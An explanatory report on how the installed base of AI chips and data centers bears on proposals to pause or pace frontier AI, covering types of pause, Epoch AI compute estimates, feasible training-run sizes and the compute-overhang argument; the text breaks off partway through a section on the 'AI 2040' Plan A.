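# Installed AI Data Centers as an Obstacle to Pausing or Slowing Frontier AI

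## What is a pause on frontier AI, and why do existing data centers matter to it?

A pause on frontier AI is a temporary halt to making the most capable AI models more capable. Governments could impose one by law or agree on one by treaty, or the few frontier companies could agree on one among themselves. Pacing is a milder measure that lets progress continue, but deliberately slower than the companies could manage.

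Existing hardware is an obstacle to both pausing and slowing frontier AI. Companies train and run their models on specialized chips in large data centers, and the processing capacity of these chips is called compute. By late 2026, companies had built many such data centers and were building more, so anyone designing a pause has to decide what happens to them.

The case for a pause is mostly that developers need more time to make AI safe. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at the AI company Anthropic but writes for himself, gives the basic argument: making each generation of AI safe takes work, and if developers build the next generation before they finish that work, humanity could lose control of what they build. Some employees of AI companies want at least the option to slow down. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, reports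 that more than 1,000 employees of frontier companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing.

Much of the opposition to a pause has nothing to do with data centers. Some people think loss of control is far-fetched. Others point out that a pause would delay the benefits of safe AI while about 60 million people die each year. An international pause might need an authority so powerful that it would itself be dangerous, or democracies might lose their lead over authoritarian states. Ideas are also much harder to police than chips. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a rogue project with a tenth of the leader's compute would catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years. Carlsmith sets aside the first objection and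 takes the others seriously, but still thinks a pause of a few years could be worthwhile.

### What the chips do

Training is the computation that produces a model from vast amounts of data. Inference is running the finished model to serve users. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) describes training as the most compute-intensive part of developing a model. A single answer takes almost no compute by comparison, but there are a great many users. OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between inference and research and development (R&D), according to reported figures used in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

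Most of the R&D half goes to work other than the final training runs of released models. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared what three companies spent on R&D compute with what the final runs behind their released models would have cost. The final runs came to about 10% of that spending at OpenAI in 2024, 12% at the Chinese developer Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax, another Chinese developer. The rest went to experiments at various scales, synthetic training data, and models that were never released. The sample is small, the error bars are wide, and the figures measure dollars, not operations. Still, if OpenAI's 2024 ratio held in 2025, its final runs used roughly a twentieth of its total compute.

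Safety research also needs chips, and has had trouble getting them. OpenAI promised its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems smarter than people, 20% of the compute it had secured as of July 2023. The team never got close to that amount, according to every source who spoke to Fortune (2024), and managers routinely turned down its requests for extra capacity. AI Futures Project expects most research to mix safety and capabilities work, which complicates any rule that allows one and forbids the other.

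The same chips can do all of these jobs. In an interview transcribed as Sozai's *Inside Anthropic’s $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment*, Anthropic's chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, said the company uses its chips "fungibly" for developing models, for internal work and for customers. It can change the split on fairly short notice, though it keeps a minimum for model development even when that leaves too little for customers. This works partly because in reinforcement learning, a stage of training, chips run the model much as they would for a paying customer. The model attempts tasks and receives a score, which Rao described as basically inference inside a sandbox with a reward attached.

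OpenAI made this switch in March 2025, when its image generator went viral and the company took "a bunch of compute from research" to keep the product running. Its president, Greg Brockman, said this in a video quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Is Going Into the New Year With Some Real Loser Energy*. Capacity also moves between companies. According to a May 2026 SpaceX filing quoted by Willison (2026), the company was training its Grok 5 model at its Colossus II site and had just agreed to rent Anthropic capacity there and at the older Colossus site for $1.25 billion a month.

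A frontier company could probably use most of the computing capacity that serves its customers today for research later. The exception is capacity owned by cloud companies such as Microsoft and Amazon, which also run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models on their own machines. The developer may be unable to take those machines back for research. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), counting or leaving out this capacity changes the estimates for the two developers by around 10% to 25%.

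### Five kinds of pause

A training cap bans any training run above a set size, measured in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations the run uses. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used the same measure, but it required US developers to report runs above 10^26 operations rather than banning them. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Work below the cap stays legal, and by Denain and Wu's figures that could be most of R&D. A company could therefore keep experimenting and look for ways to get more out of a run of the permitted size.

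A research halt goes further by stopping all work on improving capabilities, while companies keep selling access to their existing models. AI Futures Project would enforce it with an inference floor, a rule that a set share of a company's compute must serve outside customers. In a research halt the share is 100%, so any chip without a customer must sit idle. The group sees two weaknesses. Companies might stockpile generated data for later training, and human engineers would keep finding cheaper ways to run existing models. A customer could also do a developer's research for it by generating training data and sending it back. The group therefore proposes that companies agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on their customers' logs.

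With a floor below 100%, the rule becomes a compute-share limit, which is closer to pacing than to a pause. AI Futures Project suggests 70% for outside customers and 25% for safety research, leaving 5% for capabilities. Against OpenAI's roughly even split in 2025, and assuming that nearly all its R&D went to capabilities, that would be about a tenfold cut without switching off a single chip. Auditors would not have to judge what counts as safety research. They would check that the company publishes it, since a company that did capabilities work on those chips would bear the whole cost and share the results with its rivals. (The group also has a pacing proposal that ignores hardware altogether: companies could use AI models in their own AI research only if those models finished training at least, say, nine months earlier.)

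A supply halt stops companies from making AI chips or building data centers. It could target the few companies that the most advanced chips depend on, such as TSMC, which manufactures them, and ASML, which makes the machines TSMC uses. But a supply halt alone doesn't restrict chips already installed. A company could respond by moving chips from serving customers to research and training a larger model than any before it.

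In a full shutdown, the owners turn the data centers off. AI Futures Project treats this as a possible fallback for countries that want an international pause quickly. If countries had no way ready to check that a rival's chips were running only inference, each might have to switch off the large majority of its own chips for a while, though preparation would make that less likely.

### Installed chips and new ones

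The stock of compute, or installed base, is all the AI chips in working data centers on a given date, along with the buildings and power that serve them. The flow is what the industry adds to that stock in a year. A pause can stop either one without stopping the other.

| Kind of pause | Chips already installed | New chips |
|---|---|---|
| Training cap | Stay in use for everything below the cap | Keep arriving |
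| Research halt | Stay in use for customers; the rest sit idle | Keep arriving unless a separate rule stops them |
| Compute-share limit | Stay in use, in fixed proportions | Keep arriving |
| Supply halt | Stay in use for any purpose | Stop |
| Full shutdown | Go dark | Have no legal use, though factories could still make them |

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the world's stock of AI compute about tripled in 2025. About two thirds of the capacity at the end of that year was therefore less than a year old, whereas in most industries a year's additions are small next to what already exists. Halting the supply of new compute at the end of 2025 would have left about three times as much in place as halting it a year earlier.

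Holding the flow of new compute steady is a much weaker measure than stopping it. If the stock at the end of 2024 is counted as one unit, it was three units at the end of 2025, so the year's flow was two. If the industry kept adding two units a year, the stock would reach nine units by the end of 2028, triple the 2025 level, leaving aside chips that fail or retire. Epoch AI similarly points out that flat spending can still enlarge the stock for years, and that the same budget buys more compute each time because chips keep improving.

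Installed computing capacity would keep growing for a while even if chip production stopped completely. By the end of 2025, chip companies had sold the equivalent of about 20 million Nvidia H100 chips, but only about 16 million were running, assuming installation takes three months. If production had stopped then, the other four million would still have entered service.

The effect of a pause also depends on whose chips it covers. The five best-supplied frontier developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Google DeepMind) probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The rest probably went to smaller developers, open-weight models that anyone can download and run, and systems such as those that rank posts and ads. A research halt that bound only the five would therefore probably leave more than half of the world's AI compute uncovered.

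### How the installed base could hinder or help

Data centers could make a pause more expensive because their owners have already paid for them and their tenants have committed to years of payments. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) counts between $542 billion and $567 billion in commitments to future compute and infrastructure by Anthropic alone, under deals that run for as long as 20 years. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the total at roughly $800 billion. Some of these commitments can be ended early, including the May 2026 deals with SpaceX, which either side can end on 90 days' notice. The cost of a pause also depends heavily on its kind, because revenue from customers would continue during a research halt but end with a full shutdown.

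A pause could also create an overhang, a buildup of unused compute and other inputs. If companies kept installing chips while a rule barred them from doing research, they could use all of that capacity for research as soon as the rule lapsed, and capabilities might jump. AI Futures Project calls such compute "dry tinder". It worries about this more for an international agreement, which could last years or decades, than for a pause by the United States alone, which it thinks could last a year or so before China caught up. Chips used to serve customers during the pause would not be idle, but their owners could quickly move many of them back to research.

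A third difficulty is organized opposition. Many of the owners, lenders, suppliers and tenants of existing data centers lose money if building slows, and their interests overlap. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all supply Anthropic with compute, and Forlini notes that all three have also invested in the company, buy its models and compete with it. Companies that might accept a slowdown in principle also have reason not to go first. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's stock-market filing to mean that the company will not limit the pace of frontier development on its own and wants any effort to do so to cover the whole industry.

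However, the more frontier AI depends on very large data centers, the harder it should be to hide a project that breaks a pause. Frontier AI often needs thousands of specialized chips in one place, drawing a great deal of power, and Sastry and colleagues argue that this makes compute easier to detect than anything else that goes into a model. Chips are physical objects that inspectors can find and count, whereas anyone can copy data, algorithms and trained models. But from outside, a building full of chips that serve customers may look much like one full of chips that train a new model, so inspectors would still need some way to learn what the chips are running.

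## How much AI compute is installed, and how large a training run could it support?

Chip companies rarely disclose exactly how many AI chips they sell, so outsiders estimate the installed base. The most detailed public estimates come from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute. It estimates that all the chips sold by the end of 2025, working together for 100 days, could in theory have carried out a training run more than 100 times as large as the largest one publicly known. No developer could use more than a small part of those chips for one run, but the leading developers each had enough for a run several times as large as the largest known one.

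### How Epoch AI estimates the stock

Epoch AI measures AI compute in H100-equivalents (H100e), named after the Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. Its *AI Chip Sales* converts other chips to H100e by dividing their peak 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, which is about 2×10^15. Chips calculate faster with less precise numbers, and eight bits is a low precision that developers now use widely. A Google TPUv7 counts as about 2.3 H100e, and an H20, which Nvidia weakened so that it could sell it in China, counts as about 0.15.

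Nvidia supplies more than 60% of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI estimates how many chips the company sells from the revenue it reports each quarter. It splits that revenue among chip models using Nvidia's comments to investors, then divides each model's share by an estimated average price, such as $25,000 to $32,000 for an H100 in 2024. For the first quarter of 2024, Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold about 550,000 H100s and closely related H200s, with a 90% interval from 467,000 to 647,000.

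Outsiders have had one good chance to check this method against Nvidia's own figures. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100, and 3 million newer Blackwell chips, not counting China. Epoch AI's model estimated 4.3 million and about 2.5 million, both within about 15% of Huang's figures.

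The evidence for other companies is weaker. Google designs its own chips and Broadcom handles their production, so Epoch AI estimates the number of chips by dividing what it thinks Google pays Broadcom by a price per chip based on production costs. It relies on a company disclosure and the size of known data centers for Amazon, and on outside analysts for the Chinese company Huawei. Most of its uncertainty intervals extend by a factor of about 1.5 above and below the central estimate.

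Epoch AI doesn't subtract failed or retired chips from its total. AI chips probably last three to six years, though people in the industry disagree. In a stock that triples every year, only about 4% is more than three years old, so the omission has little effect on the total. The effect would be large in a long pause that stopped new chips, because the whole stock would then age together.

H100e also measures theoretical speed. Actual performance depends on memory and on how quickly chips can exchange data, especially in inference. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the world's computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, but its capacity to run AI agents (models that work through long tasks) grew 4.6-fold. H100e is therefore a better guide to how large a model companies could train than to how many customers they could serve.

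### How large the stock is and how fast it grows

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the total at more than 15 million H100e in January 2026, when its Nvidia data ran only to October 2025. The figures given earlier, 20 million sold by the end of 2025 and 16 million running, date from May 2026. The 16 million estimate assumes that installation takes three months. If it takes six, Epoch AI estimates that only about 12 million were running. The cloud company CoreWeave reported an installation time of about three months in May 2025 and had cut it to weeks by late that year, which supports the 16 million estimate.

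The latest dated total is 20.2 million H100e on March 31, 2026, in *Largest AI Data Center*. That is barely above the figure for the end of 2025, presumably because it allows for the installation lag. (The five largest chip designers had also shipped about 20 million physical chips by late 2025, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). The two numbers match by coincidence, because weak older chips and strong newer ones roughly cancel out.)

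*Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that total capacity has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022, with a 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1 times (a doubling every six to eight months). But in October 2026, Epoch AI found that growth in the capacity added each quarter had slowed, from about sixfold in 2023 to about 2.5 times a year since 2024, a doubling every nine months. It may be slowing further, but the evidence isn't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. If additions keep growing 2.5 times a year, total capacity will eventually grow at that rate too.

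Chip companies sold roughly 13 million H100e in 2025. As a rough projection, if they sell 2.5 times as much in 2026, the cumulative total will pass 50 million by the end of the year, and roughly 40 million will be running. Broadcom alone shipped 2 million H100e of Google's chips in the third quarter of 2026, more than OpenAI's entire supply at the end of 2025.

In April 2025, *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, predicted a stock of 18 million H100e by the end of 2025, 40 million by the end of 2026 and 100 million by the end of 2027. Dean based these numbers on a model of bottlenecks in chip packaging and memory. The 2025 forecast was about right and the 2026 forecast looks likely to be, so the buildout hasn't much surprised people who studied the supply chain.

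### Who owns the chips and who uses them

Hyperscalers are the few companies that own most large cloud data centers. Epoch AI estimates that five of them (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone owned about a quarter and Meta about a tenth. About 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including Chinese-made chips.

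The companies that develop frontier models mostly rent their hardware. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) explains that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent from the hyperscalers and smaller cloud companies. Google DeepMind has a wealthy parent company, but Google reserves about half of its machine-learning compute for its cloud business and uses some of the rest for products such as recommendation systems.

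Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI had access to about 1.7 million H100 equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's frontier lab 1.0 million and xAI 0.6 million. The ranking at the top is uncertain because DeepMind's figure could be anywhere from 1.0 to 2.5 million. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably used 20% to 30% of the compute that was running. Hyperscalers also run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own customers, and counting those chips might raise the share by about five percentage points.

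OpenAI's growth is the best documented because the company has disclosed its data centers' power capacity, which was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Based on the mix of chips Nvidia was selling at the time, Epoch AI converts these figures to about 0.1 million, 0.4 million and 1.7 million H100e, a 17-fold rise in two years. Compute grew faster than power because each new generation of chips does more work per watt. As a check, Epoch AI made a separate estimate from OpenAI's reported cloud spending of $16.3 billion in 2025 and got nearly the same result, 1.64 million H100e. The methods agree less well for 2024, when spending gives about 0.5 million and power about 0.4 million.

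OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between inference and research in 2025, whereas research had the larger share in 2024. If that split held at the end of 2025, research had about 0.9 million H100e, more than twice OpenAI's total supply a year earlier. OpenAI expanded research even while serving far more customers. At Anthropic, research and training still took most of the compute budget in 2025.

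### The largest possible training run

The size of a training run depends on how many chips it uses, how fast they are, how much of that speed the developer achieves and how long the run lasts:

total FLOP = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilization × seconds

Utilization is the share of the chips' peak speed that goes into useful training arithmetic. It is always well below 100%, because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. At 35% utilization, one million H100e with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP/s each would perform about 3×10^27 FLOP in a 100-day run (8.64 million seconds). Fifteen million H100e would perform about 4.5×10^28 FLOP in the same time.

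The assumptions about chip speed and utilization are both cautious. The speed of 10^15 is the H100's approximate peak for 16-bit arithmetic, about half its 8-bit peak, and Epoch AI understands that major developers now use 8-bit formats widely in training. A developer that trained entirely in 8-bit at the same utilization would get about twice as much computation from the same chips. Dean assumes 40% utilization, which would increase the computation by a further seventh.

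Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, had the largest training run with a public estimate. Epoch AI puts it at about 5×10^26 FLOP. By the same formula, a run of that size needs about 165,000 H100e for 100 days. This is plausible because Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Colossus 1 data center reached 200,000 H100e in February 2025.

| Chips in use | H100e | FLOP in 100 days | Multiple of Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
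| Half of OpenAI's supply, end of 2025 | 0.87 million | 2.6×10^27 | 5 |
| Colossus 2, the largest single site, November 2026 | 1.5 million | 4.5×10^27 | 9 |
| All of OpenAI's supply, end of 2025 | 1.7 million | 5.3×10^27 | 11 |
| Five best-supplied developers together, end of 2025 | 6.1 million | 1.9×10^28 | 37 |
| World stock as estimated in January 2026 | 15 million | 4.5×10^28 | 91 |
| Projected world stock in operation, end of 2026 | 40 million | 1.2×10^29 | 240 |

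Grok 4's record is old for this field, and developers have almost certainly passed it without publishing the figures. Epoch AI finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports growth of four to five times a year for notable models since 2010. If the largest runs kept growing fivefold a year after Grok 4, one that finished in late 2026 would use about 5×10^27 FLOP. Colossus 2, the largest site in the world, would need nearly four months to complete that run using every chip in 16-bit arithmetic, or two months in 8-bit. A single site could therefore support a run of that size, but the run would take up most of the site.

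### Why no one could use all the chips for one run

The most obvious barrier to a training run of 4.5×10^28 FLOP is that rival companies own the chips. OpenAI, the largest user, had 10% to 15% of the running total at the end of 2025. No single organization could direct 15 million H100e without a merger among competitors or a government takeover.

The chips are also spread across many sites. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* tracked 86 sites, which held an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute. The rest was in sites it had not covered. By late November it was tracking 99. Epoch AI estimates that the five largest of these are SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis (1.48 million H100e), Oracle's Abilene site for OpenAI (1.02 million), Amazon's New Carlisle campus for Anthropic (0.82 million), Meta's Prometheus (0.77 million) and Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta (0.77 million). Together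 they hold perhaps an eighth of the world's running compute. Each has a different owner, and New Carlisle runs on Amazon's own Trainium chips, while most of the others use Nvidia's.

Even a single site may not operate as one machine. Epoch AI counts buildings up to about 10 kilometers apart as one data center, whether or not a network links them, and its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) points out that owners can divide a site among several users and jobs. Colossus 2, for example, serves SpaceX's own AI division, the coding tool Cursor and Anthropic. The site estimates are also approximate, and Epoch AI's figure for a site's power is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time.

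A developer could train one model across several sites, but exchanging data between them could slow the training. In the usual method, each site trains its own copy of the model on different data, and the sites exchange corrections after every step to keep the copies identical. If the model has a trillion parameters (adjustable numbers) and the correction to each takes two bytes, each site has to send two terabytes per step. That takes 16 seconds over a connection of one terabit per second, which could easily be longer than the calculation itself. A hundred such connections would cut the time to about a sixth of a second. The sites could instead exchange corrections less often, but the copies would then differ between exchanges, and the model might learn less from the same compute.

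Developers do train across sites when they can build fast enough links. Google reported in *Gemini* (2023) that it trained its largest Gemini model on chips in several data centers. In November 2025 Microsoft announced that a dedicated fiber network would connect its Fairwater sites in Atlanta and Wisconsin so they could work on the same training job. Epoch AI estimates that the Wisconsin site had about 0.45 million H100e in the spring of 2026 and is due to double by February 2027. On those estimates, the two sites together would have about 1.2 million H100e in late 2026, less than Colossus 2 has on its own. Linking two or three sites can multiply the compute one company has available for a run, but the total is still far smaller than the world's stock.

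A developer could also make up for a shortage of chips by training for longer. Colossus 2 would need nearly three years to reach 4.5×10^28 FLOP. That would be a poor use of the data center, because training methods keep improving. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months. At that rate, a developer that waited until the end of that period to start training could get the same result with about a sixteenth of the compute.

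Most of the chips are already in use. Many serve customers, and Meta used roughly half of its own in 2025 for the systems that choose posts and ads. Demand rose further in 2026. Epoch AI reported that the hourly price of renting a chip had risen about 30% that year by May. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* forecasts a shortage soon if trends continue, especially for the long tasks that agents perform. A company that took its chips out of service for 100 days would lose customers as well as revenue.

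Data would also limit a run of this size. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, which is a word or part of a word, and a common rule of thumb calls for about 20 tokens per parameter. By those rules, 4.5×10^28 FLOP would train a model with 19 trillion parameters on about 390 trillion tokens. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos et al., 2024) estimates that all usable public text written by people totals a few hundred trillion tokens, so the run would need roughly all of it. The limit is less strict than it was in 2024 because developers now also train on model-generated data and on tasks that a computer can score.

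Breakdowns also make very large runs harder. Meta reported in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) that a run on 16,384 H100s had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. At the same failure rate per chip, a run on a million H100s would have one every three minutes, and a run on 15 million would have one every 12 seconds. Newer chips reduce the problem, since each does the work of several H100s, and engineers have become better at keeping a run going when some chips fail. But no developer has run a job on millions of chips at once.

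Some of these barriers are getting lower. Epoch AI finds that the record for compute at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and Meta's planned Hyperion site would have 3.7 million H100e in early 2028, enough for about 10^28 FLOP in 100 days. Ownership may also become less of a barrier, because OpenAI and Anthropic have been growing faster than the industry. In an illustration by Epoch AI, if the two start with 20% of the world's compute and grow a third faster than the total, they would have about 40% after two and a half years and 80% after five. A pause that bound only the frontier developers would then cover most of the world's AI compute instead of less than half.

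### The gap that exists without a pause

The largest training run one developer could carry out matters more for judging a pause than the largest run all the world's chips could theoretically support, because a developer can reassign its own chips within weeks. At the end of 2025, OpenAI could have used the half of its chips devoted to research for a 100-day run five times the size of Grok 4's, or all its chips for one 11 times the size. It had good reasons not to, since much of its research compute goes to experiments it needs to work out what to put into its next large run.

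This gap would probably remain even if the largest runs have grown on trend since Grok 4. Epoch AI expected OpenAI's compute to roughly quadruple again in 2026, to about 7 million H100e. All of it could produce about 2×10^28 FLOP in 100 days, four times the 5×10^27 that the trend implies for a late-2026 run. Some of that compute would be at sites too far apart to use in the same run, so the practical gap is smaller, perhaps about a factor of two.

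Some of the gap between the largest training run and the largest that installed chips could support would already exist when a pause began, so a fair estimate of the overhang would subtract it. Without a pause, the worldwide gap tends to shrink, because the compute used in the largest runs has grown about fivefold a year, while the installed stock has grown only two and a half to three times a year. If a pause stopped large runs while companies kept installing chips, the gap would widen.

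The gap also weakens a training cap, because a chip shortage would do very little to enforce it. At 35% utilization, Colossus 2 could complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in about 11 days, and could reach 10^26 operations, the reporting threshold in President Biden's executive order, in a little over two days.

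## How could a pause lead to a jump in capability when it ends?

A pause could end in a jump if developers came out of it with far more compute than they had when it began. People who oppose a pause on these grounds are making the overhang objection, which runs like this:

1. A rule stops developers from training more capable models.
2. While the rule lasts, companies keep installing chips.
3. The rule ends suddenly, because it expires, a government repeals it or somebody breaks it.
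4. Developers put the accumulated compute to work at once.
5. Capability then rises faster than it would have without the pause.

Even after a jump, models might be no better than they would have been on the same date without a pause. The worry is the speed of the change, because people would have to cope with several years of progress in a few months.

The argument for a jump depends heavily on how the pause ends. *Cruxes for overhang*, a post from AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, points out that a buildup of compute doesn't matter as long as the limit on training holds and nobody can evade it. But the limit could end suddenly if its term ran out, a court struck it down, or a rival country's progress alarmed the government into lifting it.

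### Where the argument came from

The idea of an overhang was originally about hardware getting ahead of software, not about pauses. In *Intelligence Explosion* (2012), Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon imagined that chips kept getting cheaper while researchers struggled to find the software for human-level AI. When somebody found it, there would already be enough hardware to run a huge number of copies. They called this a computing overhang, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom made much the same point in *Superintelligence* (2014). One reader of the AI Impacts post guessed that GPT-4 needed about 10,000 chips for training but only about eight to run, in which case the training chips could have run more than 1,000 copies.

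By 2023 people were using the idea to argue about how fast to build AI. In February of that year Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that building advanced AI sooner would probably lead to a slower takeoff, because less compute would have accumulated by then. A month later, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute asked all AI companies to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and critics used the overhang argument against it.

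Nora Belrose's *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023) gives one of the fuller versions of this argument. The letter and most other proposals would have paused AI software but not chip research, which is hard to stop because the chips have many other uses. Belrose assumed that the computing power a dollar buys would keep doubling every two and a half years, as it did from 2006 to 2021. It would be 16 times as great after ten years and 256 times after twenty, and developers could use all of that improvement as soon as a government lifted the pause. A gradual phase-out would help, but the hardware developers could legally use would still improve faster than without a pause. Belrose also doubted that political support for a careful phase-out would last, since countries outside the pause would be catching up.

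Those figures are for a very long pause. At the same rate, chips would improve by only about 15% in the six months that the letter asked for. But the calculation leaves out the number of chips, and the installed base has grown since 2022 mostly because companies have spent more on chips. At a growth rate of 3.3 times a year, the installed base grows by about 80% in six months.

In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) says that halting AI and resuming later in a worse position looks like a blunder. He sees pacing differently, because a government could speed up or slow down progress as conditions changed.

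### What can build up

Compute is only one of the things that could accumulate. A report on takeoff speeds that Tom Davidson wrote for Open Philanthropy in 2023 has a formula that helps to separate them:

effective compute in the largest run = quality of software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent on the run

Effective compute counts better software as extra hardware, so a method that needs half as many operations doubles effective compute. Its three factors could all grow during a pause, as untried algorithms, better chip designs and unspent money accumulate. Installed chips are hardware that companies have already spent money on.

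**Installed chips** are the quickest to use, since a company can move them from serving customers to research within weeks. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, give the example of a developer that cuts capabilities research from 64% of its compute to 19% under a pacing rule. When the rule ended, the developer could multiply its research compute by 3.4 without buying any chips, but that would only restore the old share. The overhang would come from chips added while the rule was in force, which at recent rates would multiply total compute by another 2.5 to 3 for each year of the rule.

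Chips also age and fail, so the overhang would eventually shrink if a pause stopped the supply of new ones. Suppose every chip lasts exactly five years and the stock had tripled every year before the halt. After three years without new chips, only a ninth of the compute would be gone, and after four years, a third. The rest, all bought in the last year before the halt, would fail during the fifth year. If chips lasted three years, the same losses would come two years sooner. Real failures would be more spread out, but a supply halt of a year or two would probably leave most of the stock in place. The buildings and power connections would last much longer and could be used for new chips.

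**Better chip designs** take longer to put to use. Engineers can keep designing during a pause, but a design adds no compute until a factory makes the chip and somebody installs it. At the rate of improvement Belrose assumed, two years of design work would give new chips about 1.7 times the performance per dollar but would not improve the chips already installed.

**Unspent money** is the hardest to predict. A developer that couldn't train larger models might save its research budget and spend it all when the pause ended. *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) estimates that sudden spending on a national scale, through a US government project, could bring the growth of training compute forward by about two years. But the pseudonymous writer wolajacy (2026) argues in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have* that investment depends on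 momentum, so a pause would probably bring an AI winter and leave only the slow improvement of chips to drive progress. If that is right, developers would have less money after a pause than before it. This seems more likely in a full shutdown than in a research halt, where customers would still be paying.

**Untried algorithms** could build up about as fast as chips. At the rate of software progress Carlsmith cites, two years of research at full pace would cut the compute needed for a given result to an eighth, while the stock of chips would grow six- to ninefold. Researchers under a training cap could do much of that work in small experiments, but they would probably miss some of the gains because, as AI Impacts notes, some methods become possible, or become the best choice, only at large scale.

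*An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* separates overhangs in investment, hardware efficiency and software efficiency, each with its own rate of use. It finds that if advanced AI is close, pausing software progress can greatly increase the maximum speed of takeoff, partly because developers could run more AI researchers from the start.

The kind of pause determines which of these can grow. The table assumes that no separate rule restricts chip design.

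| Kind of pause | Installed chips | Chip designs | Unspent money | Untried algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training cap | Grow | Improve | Little, since companies can still buy chips | Grow quickly through small experiments |
| Research halt | Grow unless a separate rule stops them | Improve | Some, from research budgets | Grow slowly, mostly on paper |
| Compute-share limit | Grow | Improve | Little | Grow slowly, and developers use them as they go |
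| Supply halt | Grow for a few months, then shrink | Improve on paper | A lot, from chip budgets | Few, since developers can use them right away |
| Full shutdown | Sit idle; new ones could pile up in warehouses | Improve | Little, since revenue stops | Grow slowly, mostly on paper |

A training cap therefore leaves developers the most to use when it ends, because it stops large training runs but lets companies prepare for them in almost every other way.

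### Catching up or carrying on

More compute doesn't guarantee that developers can make up the lost time. AI Impacts describes two simplified models of progress after a pause. In the catch-up model, developers return to the underlying curve of progress as soon as the pause ends. In the old-rate model, they resume from where they stopped at their previous speed, so a two-year pause leaves them permanently two years behind.

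Suppose the largest training run would otherwise grow fivefold a year, as it has since 2020, but a pause holds it at its starting size for two years. Suppose also that developers, if they can catch up to that trend, need three months to do so after the pause ends.

| Time since the pause began | No pause | Catch-up | Old rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 years (pause ends) | 25 | 1 | 1 |
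| 2 years 3 months | 37 | 37 | 1.5 |
| 3 years | 125 | 125 | 5 |
| 4 years | 625 | 625 | 25 |

If training compute fully catches up after the pause, the largest training run grows 37-fold in three months, whereas if growth resumes at the old rate, the largest run grows by half in that time and there is no jump.

There might not be enough chips for a 37-fold increase. After two years the stock of chips would be six to nine times as large, and when the pause began a leading developer might already have had enough chips for a run about twice as large as its last one. Together, these would allow a run roughly 12 to 18 times as large as its last one before the pause. But chip supply would have limited developers in much the same way without a pause, so the curve they were trying to rejoin would be flatter too.

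AI Impacts thinks the truth lies somewhere between the two models but doesn't know where. One way to think about it is to imagine a developer in 2018 with enough chips to train a model the size of GPT-4. If that model would have been nearly as good as GPT-4, compute was the main thing missing, and catching up after a pause should be easy. If it would have been much worse, developers needed what they learned from the models in between.

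Experience with smaller training runs probably helps developers with larger ones. AI Impacts expects a run of 10^28 FLOP to go better for a developer that completed one of 10^27 FLOP a year earlier. Progress also leads to more progress, because AI tools speed up research, revenue pays for larger runs, and strong models attract good researchers. A pause would interrupt at least some of this, so capabilities would be less likely to catch up fully to where they would have been without it. AI Impacts also doubts that any historical case is similar enough to show whether they would.

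How closely the outcome matches each of the two models should depend on the kind of pause. After a training cap, developers could draw on years of small experiments and might get most of the way back to the curve. After a full shutdown, they would have little more than ideas on paper, and progress might resume at close to its old rate, or even more slowly at first.

### The "dry tinder" calculation

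In 2026 the argument took a different form, which focuses more on AI systems that do AI research than on one enormous training run. It began as a criticism of *AI 2040*, a scenario that AI Futures Project published in July 2026. *AI 2040* recommends a policy called Plan A, in which the United States and China agree to slow AI development so that superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

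Plan A tightly limits software progress but lets compute keep growing. One reason, given by a team member in the comments on *Additional research for Plan A*, is that new algorithms could leak to covert projects, while compute could not. Another is that large models that reason in readable text may be safer than smaller ones whose reasoning people can't follow.

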